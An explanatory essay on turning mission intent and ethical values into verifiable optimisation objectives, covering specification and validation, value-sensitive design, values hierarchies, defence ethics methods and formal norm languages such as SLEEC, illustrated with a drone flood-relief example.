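# Translating mission intent and ethical values into verifiable optimisation objectives

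## What it means to turn a mission into an objective

When people give a task to an automated system, they usually say in ordinary language what they want, why they want it, and what must not happen along the way. These wishes and limits, including any they would insist on only if asked, make up the mission intent. The system works only from a mathematical function and the limits its designers have written down, and it searches for whatever scores best on the function within those limits. Someone has to translate the description into the function and limits, and someone has to check that the result still means what the people who gave the task meant.

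The checking matters because the system will not fill gaps the way a sensible employee would. *Practical Challenges for Ethical AI* (2019), a white paper from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes a bank that automates its loan decisions. A model predicts from past transactions who will repay, and the system approves whichever loans bring the most profit in the long run. If refusing every applicant from some racial minority raised profit, the system would refuse them all, even if nobody at the bank wanted that, because its designers made profit its only objective.

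### Functions, limits and policies

An objective function assigns a number to every possible outcome or course of action, and the system tries to make that number as large as possible. For a delivery van, it might be the number of parcels that reach their addresses by six o'clock. A constraint is a condition that must hold regardless of the objective function, such as the van never exceeding the speed limit. The system must therefore choose a legal route that delivers 38 parcels over one that delivers 40 but breaks the limit once. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions in every situation, so the van's policy specifies which way to turn at each junction, whatever the traffic and remaining load.

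Many systems learn their policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward after each step. The reward function supplies that number. The van might earn 1 point whenever a parcel reaches its address and 0 at every other moment. The objective function is then the total reward that a policy can expect to collect. With π for the policy and r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at each step up to the last step T, the system looks for the π that maximises

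J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where E means the average over everything chance might do, such as traffic jams. Designers write the reward function, but the policy comes out of the training, and they may have little idea how it will behave in unusual circumstances. Gradient Institute contrasts this with traditional software, where the programmer writes down the actions themselves.

### What people say and what they mean

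In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives a small example of an instruction that does not fully specify the user's intent. A user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, removing the repeated number entirely. Both results follow the instruction. A human programmer would know from context which one the user wanted, or ask. A language model relies on patterns in its training data and typically produces code that returns the first result, and this code looks fine whichever result the user wanted.

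Clear instructions can miss the intent too. Gradient Institute describes a call centre whose written rules forbid bill extensions. If a pensioner who has just paid for a partner's funeral asks for one, a human operator may well grant it anyway. The company relied on its staff to bend the rule when decency required it, so part of its intent existed only in their habits. A simple automated system built from the written rules would leave that part out.

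People also vary in which part of a task they put into words. In *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026), a study about robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions, participants watched demonstrations of a task and wrote the instruction they would give another person. The paper classifies instructions by whether they name an action, a resulting physical state or a higher-level purpose. "Put the cup in the sink", "the cup should be in the sink" and "clear the table" might all describe the same task. A robot given only the first would have no instruction to move anything else on the table, such as a plate.

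Engineers call the full written statement of what a system must and must not do, formal or informal, its specification. Verification checks that the system meets the specification, and validation checks that the specification matches what people meant. A system can pass one check and fail the other. Lahiri reports a formal specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list meets both conditions, and a verifier could formally prove that it does. The specification did not require the result to include every element the lists share.

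Validation is harder because, as Lahiri points out, only the user can say whether a specification is right. One remedy is to show users concrete cases. The TiCoder tool finds inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs, and the user judges which output is correct. In a study with 15 professional developers, correct judgements of AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that people can often recognise a wrong answer without being able to write the rule that excludes it.

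### Two traditions

Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, often traces its central worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that scored moves by weighting factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then played the move with the highest score. Newer programs adjusted the weights using the record of past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener expected trouble when machines like these pursued larger goals. A bottle factory programmed to maximise productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped. A machine that learned war from a war game might sacrifice national survival to win "on points". Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which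 a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that if we use a machine we cannot interrupt in time, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The condition about interruption matters because a wrong purpose is far less dangerous in a machine that people can watch and stop. Current work in this tradition has concentrated on the purpose itself. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats it as the "specification problem" and argues that nobody can specify a human goal exhaustively, because preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases implicit. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) uses the term "goal encoding" and also argues that formal objectives necessarily simplify. Many researchers add that a slightly wrong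 objective can do more damage the harder a system optimises it.

Value-sensitive design developed separately, among people who study how humans use computers. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, date its development from the mid 1990s, and its best-known founder is Batya Friedman of the University of Washington. A value here means whatever a person or group considers important in life, which for Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, includes morning tea and nice manners as well as justice. Designers consider both a system's users and its indirect stakeholders, the people it affects who don't use it, and combine conceptual, empirical and technical investigations to find out what is at stake for each. Dignum (2017) states in *Responsible Autonomy* that design is never value free, so designers do better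 to make the values explicit. One tool for this is the values hierarchy, a diagram that links abstract values to norms and norms to concrete design requirements. Friedman and her co-authors also cite Wiener as a forerunner, though for his earlier plea that people take control of technology. Alignment theorists mostly assume a purpose and ask whether the machine's objective matches it, whereas practitioners of value-sensitive design ask whose purpose it should be.

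### A flood, two districts and three plans

Suppose that after a flood, a fleet of drones carries medicine to two districts, North and South, each with 500 people in need. The relief coordinator's order is to "get medicine to everyone cut off, quickly, without endangering anyone, and abandon no community". Battery life and daylight limit the fleet to three possible plans.

| Plan | North | South | People served | Share served in the worse-off district |
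|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (450 people) | 10% (50 people) | 500 | 10% |
| B | 45% (225 people) | 45% (225 people) | 450 | 45% |
| C | 10% (50 people) | 90% (450 people) | 500 | 10% |

No plan reaches everyone. If the goal is instead to reach as many people as possible, A and C tie at 500 and B comes last, even though A and C are very different for a patient in South. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* describes how, in general, an incomplete objective can give quite different solutions the same score.

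Whether "abandon no community" favours B depends on what counts as abandonment, and the order sets no threshold. If a district is abandoned only when it receives nothing, every plan complies, since medicine reaches 50 people even in the neglected district. If a district is abandoned when fewer than a quarter of its patients receive medicine, only B complies. The figures so far do not cover speed or danger, so the rest of the order does not help choose between the plans either.

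An objective function that counts the people served therefore ranks A and C highest, while one that uses the share served in the worse-off district ranks B highest. Both are reasonable readings of the order, but B gets medicine to 50 fewer people. The coordinator may already have a definite view, in which case someone need only ask. But the coordinator may never have considered accepting that loss in order to treat the districts alike, and would then have to make a new decision when asked.

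*From Language to Drives* (2026) tests a system that turns a robot owner's stated purpose into missions, and each mission into a mathematical function. The function for grasping an apple, for example, reaches zero only when the gripper is holding something and the hand and the apple are in the same place. Human feedback significantly raised the share of valid missions. The paper suggests treating variation in the generated functions as a sign that the purpose is still underspecified and a reason to consult the user again.

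Institutions settle questions like the coordinator's all the time, often without noticing. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) discuss universities that use data analysis to set financial aid. A $20,000 scholarship could cover one needy student's full tuition. Splitting it into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere would bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. The split suits a university that wants the best students for the least aid, but analysts would give a different answer to one that wants the most diverse class with a given graduation rate. Passi and Barocas also observed a corporate data science team for six months and found that its problem definitions were always negotiable and rarely worked out with ethics explicitly in mind. One team is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the pressures they describe,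 such as which data are available, are hardly unique to it.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Bias, in the broadest sense used here, is a systematic departure introduced by translating a mission into an objective. People use the word for at least three different departures, and correcting one may not correct the others.

Statisticians use "bias" to mean a kind of measurement error. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, defines it as a systematic distortion, unlike random error, which balances out on average. If the drones' clocks record every delivery as two minutes faster than it was, the figures are biased even though no district is worse off.

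When most people call a system biased, they mean that it treats groups unequally. Under plan A, South gets a ninth of the service that North gets, even if every clock and head count is perfect. NIST notes that an institution can disadvantage a group without ill will, simply because the majority follows existing rules.

In the remaining sense, the translator's values replace the stakeholders'. An engineer who thinks of deliveries as throughput may write "maximise people served" without realising that the residents care more that neither district is left behind. NIST's category of human bias is similar, but it concerns errors of thinking, and the engineer may not have made one. Passi and Barocas describe a closer example, in which an employer wants personable sales staff, finds personability hard to measure, and ends up defining a good employee as the one with the highest predicted sales.

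The senses can also occur together. Police arrests are a distorted measure of crime, and Passi and Barocas point out that the distortion differs by race. A model trained on arrest records will repeat this distortion, and testing the model against more arrest records will not reveal the problem.

### What can get lost at each stage

*When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a paper on diffusion models (the technique behind many image generators), describes four steps in turning intent into objectives: expressing the intent, putting it in machine-readable form, constructing proxies and coordinating the objectives. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly. Each step may lose context, differences between individuals or the relations among goals. As a result, a system can estimate its proxy accurately and optimise it successfully, yet still fail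 to produce what the user wants.

For the drones, the first step is to establish the intent, and this can leave out people nobody asks and things nobody thinks to mention. For example, some medicines spoil in the heat, but the order doesn't include this. The next step is to write rules. "Without endangering anyone" might become a minimum height over houses, and the rules then omit any danger not listed, along with a human pilot's discretion. The designers also have to choose the form of the objective. The coordinator may have meant "abandon no community" as a firm limit, but if it becomes one term in a sum, enough deliveries to North can outweigh it.

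Measures also leave out part of what the mission intended. A drone can record that it dropped a parcel, but a parcel on a roof then counts the same as one in a nurse's hands. If trade-offs, such as how many minutes of delay one more patient is worth, are set by averaging everybody's answers, the result may be a figure that none of them would accept. Verification removes nothing more from the specification, but it covers only what the specification contains, and its results often hold only for a model in which wind and batteries behave as the engineers assumed. Testers then stress the system to see whether it finds high-scoring plans that nobody wanted, but problems in situations they don't try stay hidden until a real flood.

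Some of the intent may be impossible to express as a formula, such as the wish that frightened people should not have to scramble for parcels in the mud. That intent is lost unless someone preserves it in another form. A check for bias has to cover all the stages of the translation together, because several small losses can all affect South even if none looks serious on its own.

The order of work is not strict. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) set out their own five-stage process, from listing what an agent can do to verifying that it follows its rules. They expect developers to return to earlier stages when problems arise later. An agent that fails at any stage does not go into service, which they count as a valid outcome. Gradient Institute similarly advises that AI may be the wrong tool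 where designers cannot encode a reasonable ethical intent. In the flood example, a human dispatcher could choose between A, B and C while the drones work out the routes.

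## Establishing the intent and whose values count

Armies have long had to write orders for people who will be out of reach when the plan goes wrong. In US Army doctrine, commanders therefore add a statement of their intent to their orders. It gives the purpose of the operation, the key tasks the force as a whole must carry out, and the end state, meaning how things should stand when the operation is over. Commanders try to keep the statement short enough for officers two levels below them to remember.

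Stating the purpose lets subordinates depart from the letter of an order. For example, a platoon might have orders to hold a bridge so that an ambulance convoy can cross at noon. At eleven, the convoy finds its road blocked and heads for a ford two kilometres upstream. If the lieutenant knows the purpose of the order, the platoon will move to the ford without waiting for permission that may never come. Otherwise, it will stay at the bridge. Army doctrine calls this use of judgement disciplined initiative, though the lieutenant must still obey the law and the commander's other restrictions.

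The relief coordinator in the flood example could write a similar statement. The purpose might be to prevent deaths and lasting harm from a lack of medicine until the road reopens. The key tasks might be to deliver to both districts and to keep track of who still needs what. In the end state, every patient has enough medicine to last until then, and no drone has hurt anyone. A human pilot who found the drop point under water would know from this statement to look for the patients elsewhere. The route-planning software would do so only if someone had built the purpose into its objective function.

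A commander's intent has two weaknesses as a starting point for that work. Commanders may state a means as if it were the purpose, and the people who live near the bridge have no part in writing the intent. That exclusion may suit an army, but a relief coordinator has less claim to decide alone what the residents of South would count as abandonment.

### Asking why it matters

In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney recommends separating means from purposes by asking why each stated objective matters. If the answer is another objective, the first was a means, and the analyst asks the same question about the new one. When people answer that the objective simply matters, they have reached what Keeney calls a fundamental objective. He defines fundamental objectives relative to the decision at hand, because almost any series of these questions can continue until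 it reaches "a good life", which no single decision controls.

In one of Keeney's examples, an official proposes minimising the distance that trucks carry hazardous material, because shorter trips mean fewer accidents and lower costs. Accidents matter because they kill people on the road and can expose the public to the material, and exposure matters because it damages health. Health matters for its own sake, so that chain stops there. Writing out the chain makes it easy to see that the shortest route, which an optimiser told to minimise distance would choose, may run through a city and expose more people than a longer one.

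The same question changes what "quickly" means in the coordinator's order. Speed matters because some patients will fall dangerously ill when their medicine runs out. A diabetic with one day of insulin left cannot wait until the day after tomorrow, but someone with three weeks of blood-pressure tablets can. An objective that rewards a low average delivery time does not distinguish between them. Rewarding delivery before each patient's last dose runs out would be better, although the planners would then need a list of how much medicine each patient has left.

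Keeney also asks the reverse question, "How could we achieve this?" Someone working down from "prevent harm from missing medicine" will probably point out that the medicine has to be usable when it arrives, and that insulin left in the sun may not be. This is one way to recover the heat requirement that the order left out.

"Abandon no community" is harder, because two sensible coordinators could answer differently. One might say that people in neglected districts die unnoticed, so spreading deliveries is a means of preventing deaths. Another might say that both districts have an equal claim on public help, so abandoning neither is a fundamental objective. The drones may largely bypass South under the first answer, as long as nobody there comes to serious harm, but not under the second.

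### Finding the people an order affects

Keeney's questions clarify the values of the people consulted, but value-sensitive design offers more guidance on whom to consult. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, describe its three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, designers work out who is affected, which values are at stake and what those values mean in this setting. In empirical investigations, they use interviews, surveys and observation to find out what the affected people need and think. In technical investigations, they build and evaluate solutions that might support the values. The three overlap and can come in any order. For instance, the designers might find that a first prototype of the drone frightens children, then go back and ask whose peace of mind they had overlooked.

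In the flood scenario, a nurse who unloads the parcels is a direct stakeholder. Indirect stakeholders would include a family living under the flight path, and patients outside the flood zone whose pharmacy has given its stock to the relief effort. The coordinator's order mentions neither, unless "without endangering anyone" covers them.

An ethical matrix can help a team notice stakeholders it has forgotten. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (Muhlenbach, 2020) uses this tool, which Ben Mepham first proposed for bioethics. The matrix has a row for each stakeholder and a column for each value, and the team records in each cell what the value requires for that stakeholder. In Muhlenbach's matrix for a music streaming service, equity for artists means an equal chance of being recommended regardless of popularity, while equity for listeners means an equal chance of discovering interesting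 music. Diversity matters to both groups but not to small record labels, which often specialise in one genre. Muhlenbach also advises including those who cannot speak for themselves, by which he means animals and nature. In a flood, the same advice would cover unconscious patients and small children.

Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum (2022) propose a more exhaustive version in *Let it RAIN for Social Good*. For every combination of a value, a stakeholder concern and a relevant feature of the technology, the team considers how the feature could threaten the value for those stakeholders. The features of a voice-controlled home system, for example, include passive recording and the processing of data elsewhere. Being this thorough takes a lot of work, since a team with five values, six stakeholder groups and ten features would have 300 combinations to consider.

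Designers who fill in a grid at a desk are still guessing about other people. Aizenberg and van den Hoven recommend putting imagined scenarios to stakeholders, including ones in which somebody misuses the technology, and postponing the obvious technical solution so that people can suggest others. They also warn that some participants may fall silent or be silenced, which designers should take as a reason to step back. It also helps to ask what an activity does besides reaching its goal. A carer who lifts a patient from bed into a wheelchair also builds a relationship in which the patient is more likely to be honest about symptoms. A volunteer who brings medicine by boat may notice a fever that a drone dropping a parcel would miss.

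### From values to requirements

These conversations produce statements that don't belong on the same level of a list, such as "Nobody should be forgotten", "tell us when it's coming" and "keep the insulin cool". In 2013, the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed sorting such statements into a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. A norm can require or forbid something. In IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, the value of autonomy leads to a command to support users' autonomy and a ban on manipulating their decisions. One resulting requirement is that the system always show the user the available options.

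The links mean different things depending on the direction in which one reads them. Reading upwards, each item exists "for the sake of" the one above it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four forms this can take, which are easy to illustrate with the drones:

- The lower item is a means to the higher one, as flying insulin to a diabetic is a means to her health.
- The lower item is a goal that contributes to the higher one, as reaching every urgent case contributes to abandoning nobody.
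- The lower item makes the higher one possible without contributing directly. An up-to-date patient list delivers no medicine, but nobody can share medicine fairly without one.
- The lower item removes an obstacle, as announcements in a second language do for residents who don't speak the first.

Each step down makes the item above more specific. Brännström and colleagues express this as "X counts as Y in context Z". For example, a parcel in a nurse's hands counts as a delivery in a district with a working clinic. In Aizenberg and van den Hoven's example, stakeholders take privacy to require informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased, and consent then becomes a rule that people must opt in. Such steps are not deductions, because the word "privacy" does not entail those norms, and in another setting the same norms might be insufficient or irrelevant.

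Since logic cannot validate the steps, van de Poel proposes other tests. A norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together should be sufficient to do the value justice. Meeting a requirement should count as an instance of meeting the norm above it.

His own example is a housing system for laying hens, where the value is animal welfare. One norm is that a hen should have enough living space, and another is that there should be laying nests. In the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of one of his lectures, *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), "enough living space" becomes at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area, both of which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

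But 450 cm² is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. It was the legal minimum for new cages in the European Community from 1988, so a cage could meet the specification exactly and still leave people doubting that a hen in it had enough space. That is a failure of validation, which measuring cages would not have revealed. European legislators raised the minimum to 550 cm² from 2003 and banned cages of this type from 2012, though they still allowed larger ones with a nest and a perch.

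The trouble may start at a higher level, with how the value itself is defined. Ethologists often define animal welfare as meeting the needs animals have in natural circumstances. Defining it by how the animals feel, perhaps measured through stress, could lead to different norms. Van de Poel calls this step conceptualisation. His slides, published by KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, describe it as clarifying what a value means in general, before specification adapts it to a particular case. The lecture account reasonably criticises his diagram for having no level for this step. It also cites an example from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum. Designers of a hospital records system might understand privacy as letting only authorised staff see particular fields. If privacy instead means control over information about oneself, the default might be that only the patient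 has access.

An audience member at the lecture asked whether someone who cares about hens should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was important but said his approach doesn't cover it. The hierarchy starts after somebody has decided what to build, so a team has to ask separately whether to build it.

### Two hierarchies for "abandon no community"

The coordinator's two answers to Keeney's question lead to different hierarchies. Suppose that in each district, 40 of the 500 patients will be seriously harmed unless medicine reaches them today. The table compares the two answers using the three plans from the flood example. Plans A and C each neglect one district, while plan B treats both alike.

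| | Protection from serious harm | Comparable help |
|---|---|---|
| Why abandonment is wrong | People in a neglected district die or suffer lasting harm | Both communities have an equal claim on public help |
| Norm | Nobody in any district comes to serious harm for lack of medicine | No district gets much less help than another |
| Requirement | All 40 urgent patients in each district receive medicine today, before anyone else there | The shares served in the two districts differ by at most 10 percentage points |
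| Plans that comply | A, B and C | B |
| Most people served | 500 | 450 |

Under the first reading, plan A is acceptable because its 50 deliveries to South can cover all 40 urgent cases. Under the second, it fails by a wide margin because the districts are 80 points apart. Both readings are defensible, and a coordinator could adopt either without misunderstanding her own order.

Van de Poel's tests expose a weakness in each requirement. The requirement for comparable help is insufficient because a fleet that stayed on the ground would pass by serving 0% of patients in both districts, much as an empty list satisfied the specification that Lahiri describes. Adding a minimum, such as a quarter of the patients in each district, closes that gap. The requirement about urgent patients depends on the figure of 40 being correct. If South really has 60 such patients, plan A leaves at least ten of them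 without medicine. It is also doubtful whether this norm is an appropriate response to the value, since residents of South might well call it abandonment if 450 people went without medicine while North was almost fully served.

Van de Poel suggests using the hierarchy to find out where people disagree. Here, the residents and the coordinator might disagree about why abandonment is wrong, in which case they need to discuss what they owe each other. Or they might agree about that and differ only over whether the permitted gap should be 10 points or 20, in which case they need to settle on a number. How to combine their views if they still disagree is a separate problem. Once they agree on a norm, somebody can write it as a formal rule, for example in SLEEC, a language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements.

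### What standards and defence methods add

An organisation using the values hierarchy also needs to know who draws the diagram, when, and what happens to it afterwards. IEEE 7000, a standard the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, sets out a process for this. A team describes how the system will operate, elicits stakeholders' values, ranks them and derives "ethical value requirements", which can apply to the organisation as well as the technology. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (Stiehle, Funke and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard back to value-sensitive design. The standard's main addition is a record that lets an outsider follow a requirement back to the value behind it. Since the standard governs the process, a team could follow every step and still settle on bad values.

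Australian defence researchers Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) based their report, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, on a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019 with 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants noted that existing lists of ethical principles could contradict each other, so the report offers questions instead. It groups 20 topics under five "facets": responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Under governance, for example, the question is how people control the AI, and the topics include effectiveness, transparency and resilience.

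The method comes with three tools. Developers use a checklist to describe the military context, the decisions the AI will support and how it will work with human operators. A risk matrix lists, for each project activity, the ethical topic it addresses, the risk of ignoring that topic, the planned action, a timeline and the people responsible. In larger programmes with high ethical risk, the contractor also writes a formal legal and ethical plan. Unlike a values hierarchy, these tools make it less likely that a risk is left with nobody responsible for it. The report gives only its participants' views and is not official defence policy.

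*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) was the first formal application of the method. It examined a hypothetical deployable version of experimental software that lets one operator direct many uncrewed vehicles. In a 2018 exercise, a single operator managed 17. The operator chooses a "play", such as "search an area", and the software proposes a vehicle and a plan. The study found that the defence department needed clearer rules on who is accountable for decisions made with AI, better training for operators and developers, and a policy on data.

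One of its findings is that if the software offers only a few plays, an operator may see a better way to proceed but be unable to order it. The operator then knows the intent but, unlike the lieutenant at the bridge, cannot act on it. Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether it would be fair to hold the operator accountable for a bad outcome. They suggest tools for designing new plays on the spot, and also that a less efficient algorithm may sometimes be preferable if it better fits how people are supposed to make decisions.

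They were less satisfied with parts of the method. Terms such as "governance" and "accountability" had unusual meanings, so they asked for a glossary. The method covered too many topics for every project to examine fully, so they proposed rating each topic's risk from 1 to 3 to decide where to spend time. They had only one full-time post for about three months. Two of the six experts they interviewed were co-authors of the case study, and one of those two had been the lead author of the method. The study is good evidence that the questions can reveal real gaps, but weak evidence that an independent team would find the same ones.

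### How the choice of people and questions shapes the answer

The Canberra workshop also shows how a carefully run consultation can narrow the values it produces. Only 56 of the 104 attendees used the online platform where participants proposed and rated ethical hypotheses. The organisers had seeded the platform with some hypotheses of their own and others adapted from IEEE's earlier ethical guidelines. To advance, a hypothesis needed agreement from more than 80% of those who voted on it and a high evidence score, in which evidence against it cancelled evidence for it. These rules work well for finding common ground but poorly for finding objections that only a minority holds, and the people a system would harm are often a minority.

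To help more people speak up, the organisers let participants contribute remotely and kept the platform open for 30 days after the workshop. In earlier uses of the platform, junior staff had proposed more ideas than senior staff and had gained more support for them, the reverse of what happens in many meetings. One of the report's authors owned the platform and declared this interest.

Evidence from outside defence suggests that the values a team identifies depend a good deal on whom it consults. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2022) surveyed 175 AI practitioners and a representative sample of 743 Americans about values such as fairness and privacy. The practitioners rated these values as less important overall than the public did, and prioritised different ones. Women and Black respondents rated them as more important than other groups did. A team that consults only its own engineers is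 therefore likely to introduce bias by replacing the stakeholders' priorities with its own, even if everyone answers honestly.

The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were worded as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded as deaths, only 22% chose the certain one. Later replications found a smaller effect. The coordinator could describe plan B to residents as "both districts get the same" or as "50 fewer people get their medicine". Both descriptions are true, but using only one would partly determine the answer.

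Ethical theories can act as frames too. The empirical study *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* concludes that different theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology. A nurse asked about consequences may talk about how many patients recover, but when asked about duties, she may talk about the promise she made to her own district. The study therefore recommends using several theories.

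People also leave out things they care about. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked participants to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, then to choose the relevant ones from a longer list. Participants had missed nearly half of the objectives they later marked as relevant, and they rated the missed objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed. An open question alone is therefore not enough, so an interviewer could also show residents a ready-made list, but only after they have written their own, because a ready-made list reflects the values of whoever wrote it.

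### Who decides which values are legitimate

Even a perfectly representative consultation would only establish what people value. In *What Values in Design?* (2011), the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argues that value-sensitive design cannot determine from this what designers ought to do. She writes that it lacks a clear method for identifying stakeholders and an ethical theory for deciding between conflicting values. It also risks the naturalistic fallacy, here the mistake of inferring that something is right from the fact that people want it.

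The flood example illustrates the objection. Suppose many residents of South are recent migrants, and most people in North say in interviews that established residents should come first. This view counts as a value under value-sensitive design's broad definition. If the designers leave it out, they must be relying on some moral principle that didn't come from the interviews.

Some defenders accept the point and propose a principle to address it. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren (2018) argue that practitioners need to add explicit ethical commitments to the method and justify them. Aizenberg and van den Hoven start from the values in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity) and consult stakeholders about what those require in a given context. Equality would presumably rule out North's demand. Aizenberg and van den Hoven acknowledge that human rights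 are somewhat controversial and that other cultures might start elsewhere. Choosing a charter also lets its drafters decide whose values count. Stiehle and colleagues make a similar point about the EU's Digital Markets Act, which they describe as itself a product of stakeholders and their interests.

Another reply is that every ethical method has a starting point that can be questioned. When an audience member at the Delft lecture asked how to show that privacy matters, van de Poel answered that one has to appeal to other values, such as moral autonomy. The reasons may end in a value that needs no further support, or form a network in which the values support each other. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* recommends using several ethical theories, which is consistent with this view but does not settle what to do when the theories disagree.

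Manders-Huits seems right that consultation cannot justify itself, but this is a bigger problem in some cases than in others. Almost any ethical theory would reject a demand to put migrants last, so designers can exclude it without first settling which theory is true. But some reasonable theories favour protection from serious harm and others favour comparable help, so someone with a public mandate has to choose between them. An engineer who makes that choice while writing the objective function has no such mandate, and the residents may never learn that there was a choice.

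### How much is known about this step

Stiehle and colleagues report that a systematic review of ethical values in software systems, by Razieh Alidoosti and colleagues (2025), found only two studies on how to move from abstract values to concrete requirements. Patricia Lago is an author of both papers, so the later one does not independently confirm the finding.

The count of two is too low for everything published, but it is more plausible for the software studies that met the review's criteria. Van de Poel works through an example about hens, Aizenberg and van den Hoven derive an opt-in rule from the value of privacy, and Brännström and colleagues offer a step-by-step algorithm. Stiehle and colleagues also cite earlier work that turned privacy into design strategies. They themselves derived eight design strategies, such as letting users change default settings, from the 109 explanatory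 recitals of the Digital Markets Act. They then matched these to 15 tactics in the compliance reports of five large companies, such as letting users uninstall pre-installed apps.

Examples of these methods in use are much easier to find than evidence that they lead to the right requirements. Brännström and colleagues warn that interpreting values for each new application takes considerable expertise and "may produce diverse results". The compliance reports provide some support for this. Alphabet and Apple had the same duty to open their platforms to competitors, but Alphabet could rely largely on Android's existing openness, while Apple required outside developers to request access and meet conditions. Researchers could test the methods directly by giving the same order to several independent teams, comparing their requirements, and asking the people who issued the order which requirements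 match what they meant.

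## Writing norms as formal rules and checking them for conflicts

A computer cannot check a norm such as "the drones must not endanger anyone", because it doesn't refer to anything a camera can detect or a motor can do. Someone has to decide which events count as danger, what the drone should do when one occurs, and how soon. Once a team has written several rules in this form, software can search for situations in which they conflict, including ones nobody on the team has imagined.

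Calinescu and colleagues show how a norm can become a rule, using a prototype care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One principle was respect for the user's autonomy. No sensor measures autonomy, so the proxy was the user's assent, which the robot can detect through speech recognition. A rule can therefore refer to assent, but assent does not fully capture autonomy, since people sometimes agree because they are confused or afraid.

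### Logic for time and logic for duty

Temporal logic is a notation for how things may change over time. In its linear version, a system's history is a sequence of moments, and each basic statement is true or false at each moment. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use the instruction "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", which becomes

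◇ street_5 ∧ □ ¬ parking_lot_2

Here ◇ means "at some moment", □ means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Another operator, "until", expresses instructions such as "stay out of the parking lot until you reach house 4".

A small mistake in translation can change the meaning. The formula ◇(street_5 ∧ ¬parking_lot_2) is also valid notation, but it only requires that the robot at some moment be at street 5 and outside the parking lot, so the robot could drive through the lot on its way there. Schön and colleagues therefore count a translation as correct only if exactly the same histories satisfy it and the intended formula. Software can check this in a benchmark, where the intended formula is recorded, but in practice the intended meaning usually isn't written down.

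Deontic logic is about what ought to happen. If O p means "p is obligatory", its standard version includes the principle

O p → ¬O ¬p

which means that nobody who is obliged to do something is also obliged not to do it. Obligations differ from temporal formulas in that they survive being broken. Once the robot has entered the parking lot, "the robot never enters the lot" is simply false, but "the robot ought not to enter the lot" is still true, and a further duty to leave may follow from it.

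Standard deontic logic also has odd consequences. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that a duty to post a letter would imply a duty to post it or burn it. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, who work on naval robots, object in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (2022) that deontic approaches often run into philosophical problems and are hard to scale up or deploy. A more practical drawback for a team writing rules is that the principle above assumes duties never conflict. Rules written by nurses, lawyers and engineers often do, so the team needs a way to find the conflicts.

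### The parts of a SLEEC rule

SLEEC is a small language that reads almost like English but has an exact enough meaning for software to analyse. The care robot's first rule is

```
R1  when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
    unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

MealTime is the trigger, the event that activates the rule. InformUser is the response, and its deadline is ten minutes. The "unless" clause is a defeater, which replaces the normal response if the user is busy. Event names start with a capital letter, and the names of measures, such as userOccupied, start with a small letter. The robot can read a measure whenever it needs to.

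A rule can also have a guard, which is a condition attached to the trigger. For example, "when MealTime and userAtHome" would make R1 apply only at mealtimes when the user is at home. If the guard is false, the rule does not apply. If a defeater is true, the robot carries out the defeater's response instead of the rule's, or does nothing if the defeater has no response. If several defeaters are true, the robot follows the last one, which is the outermost.

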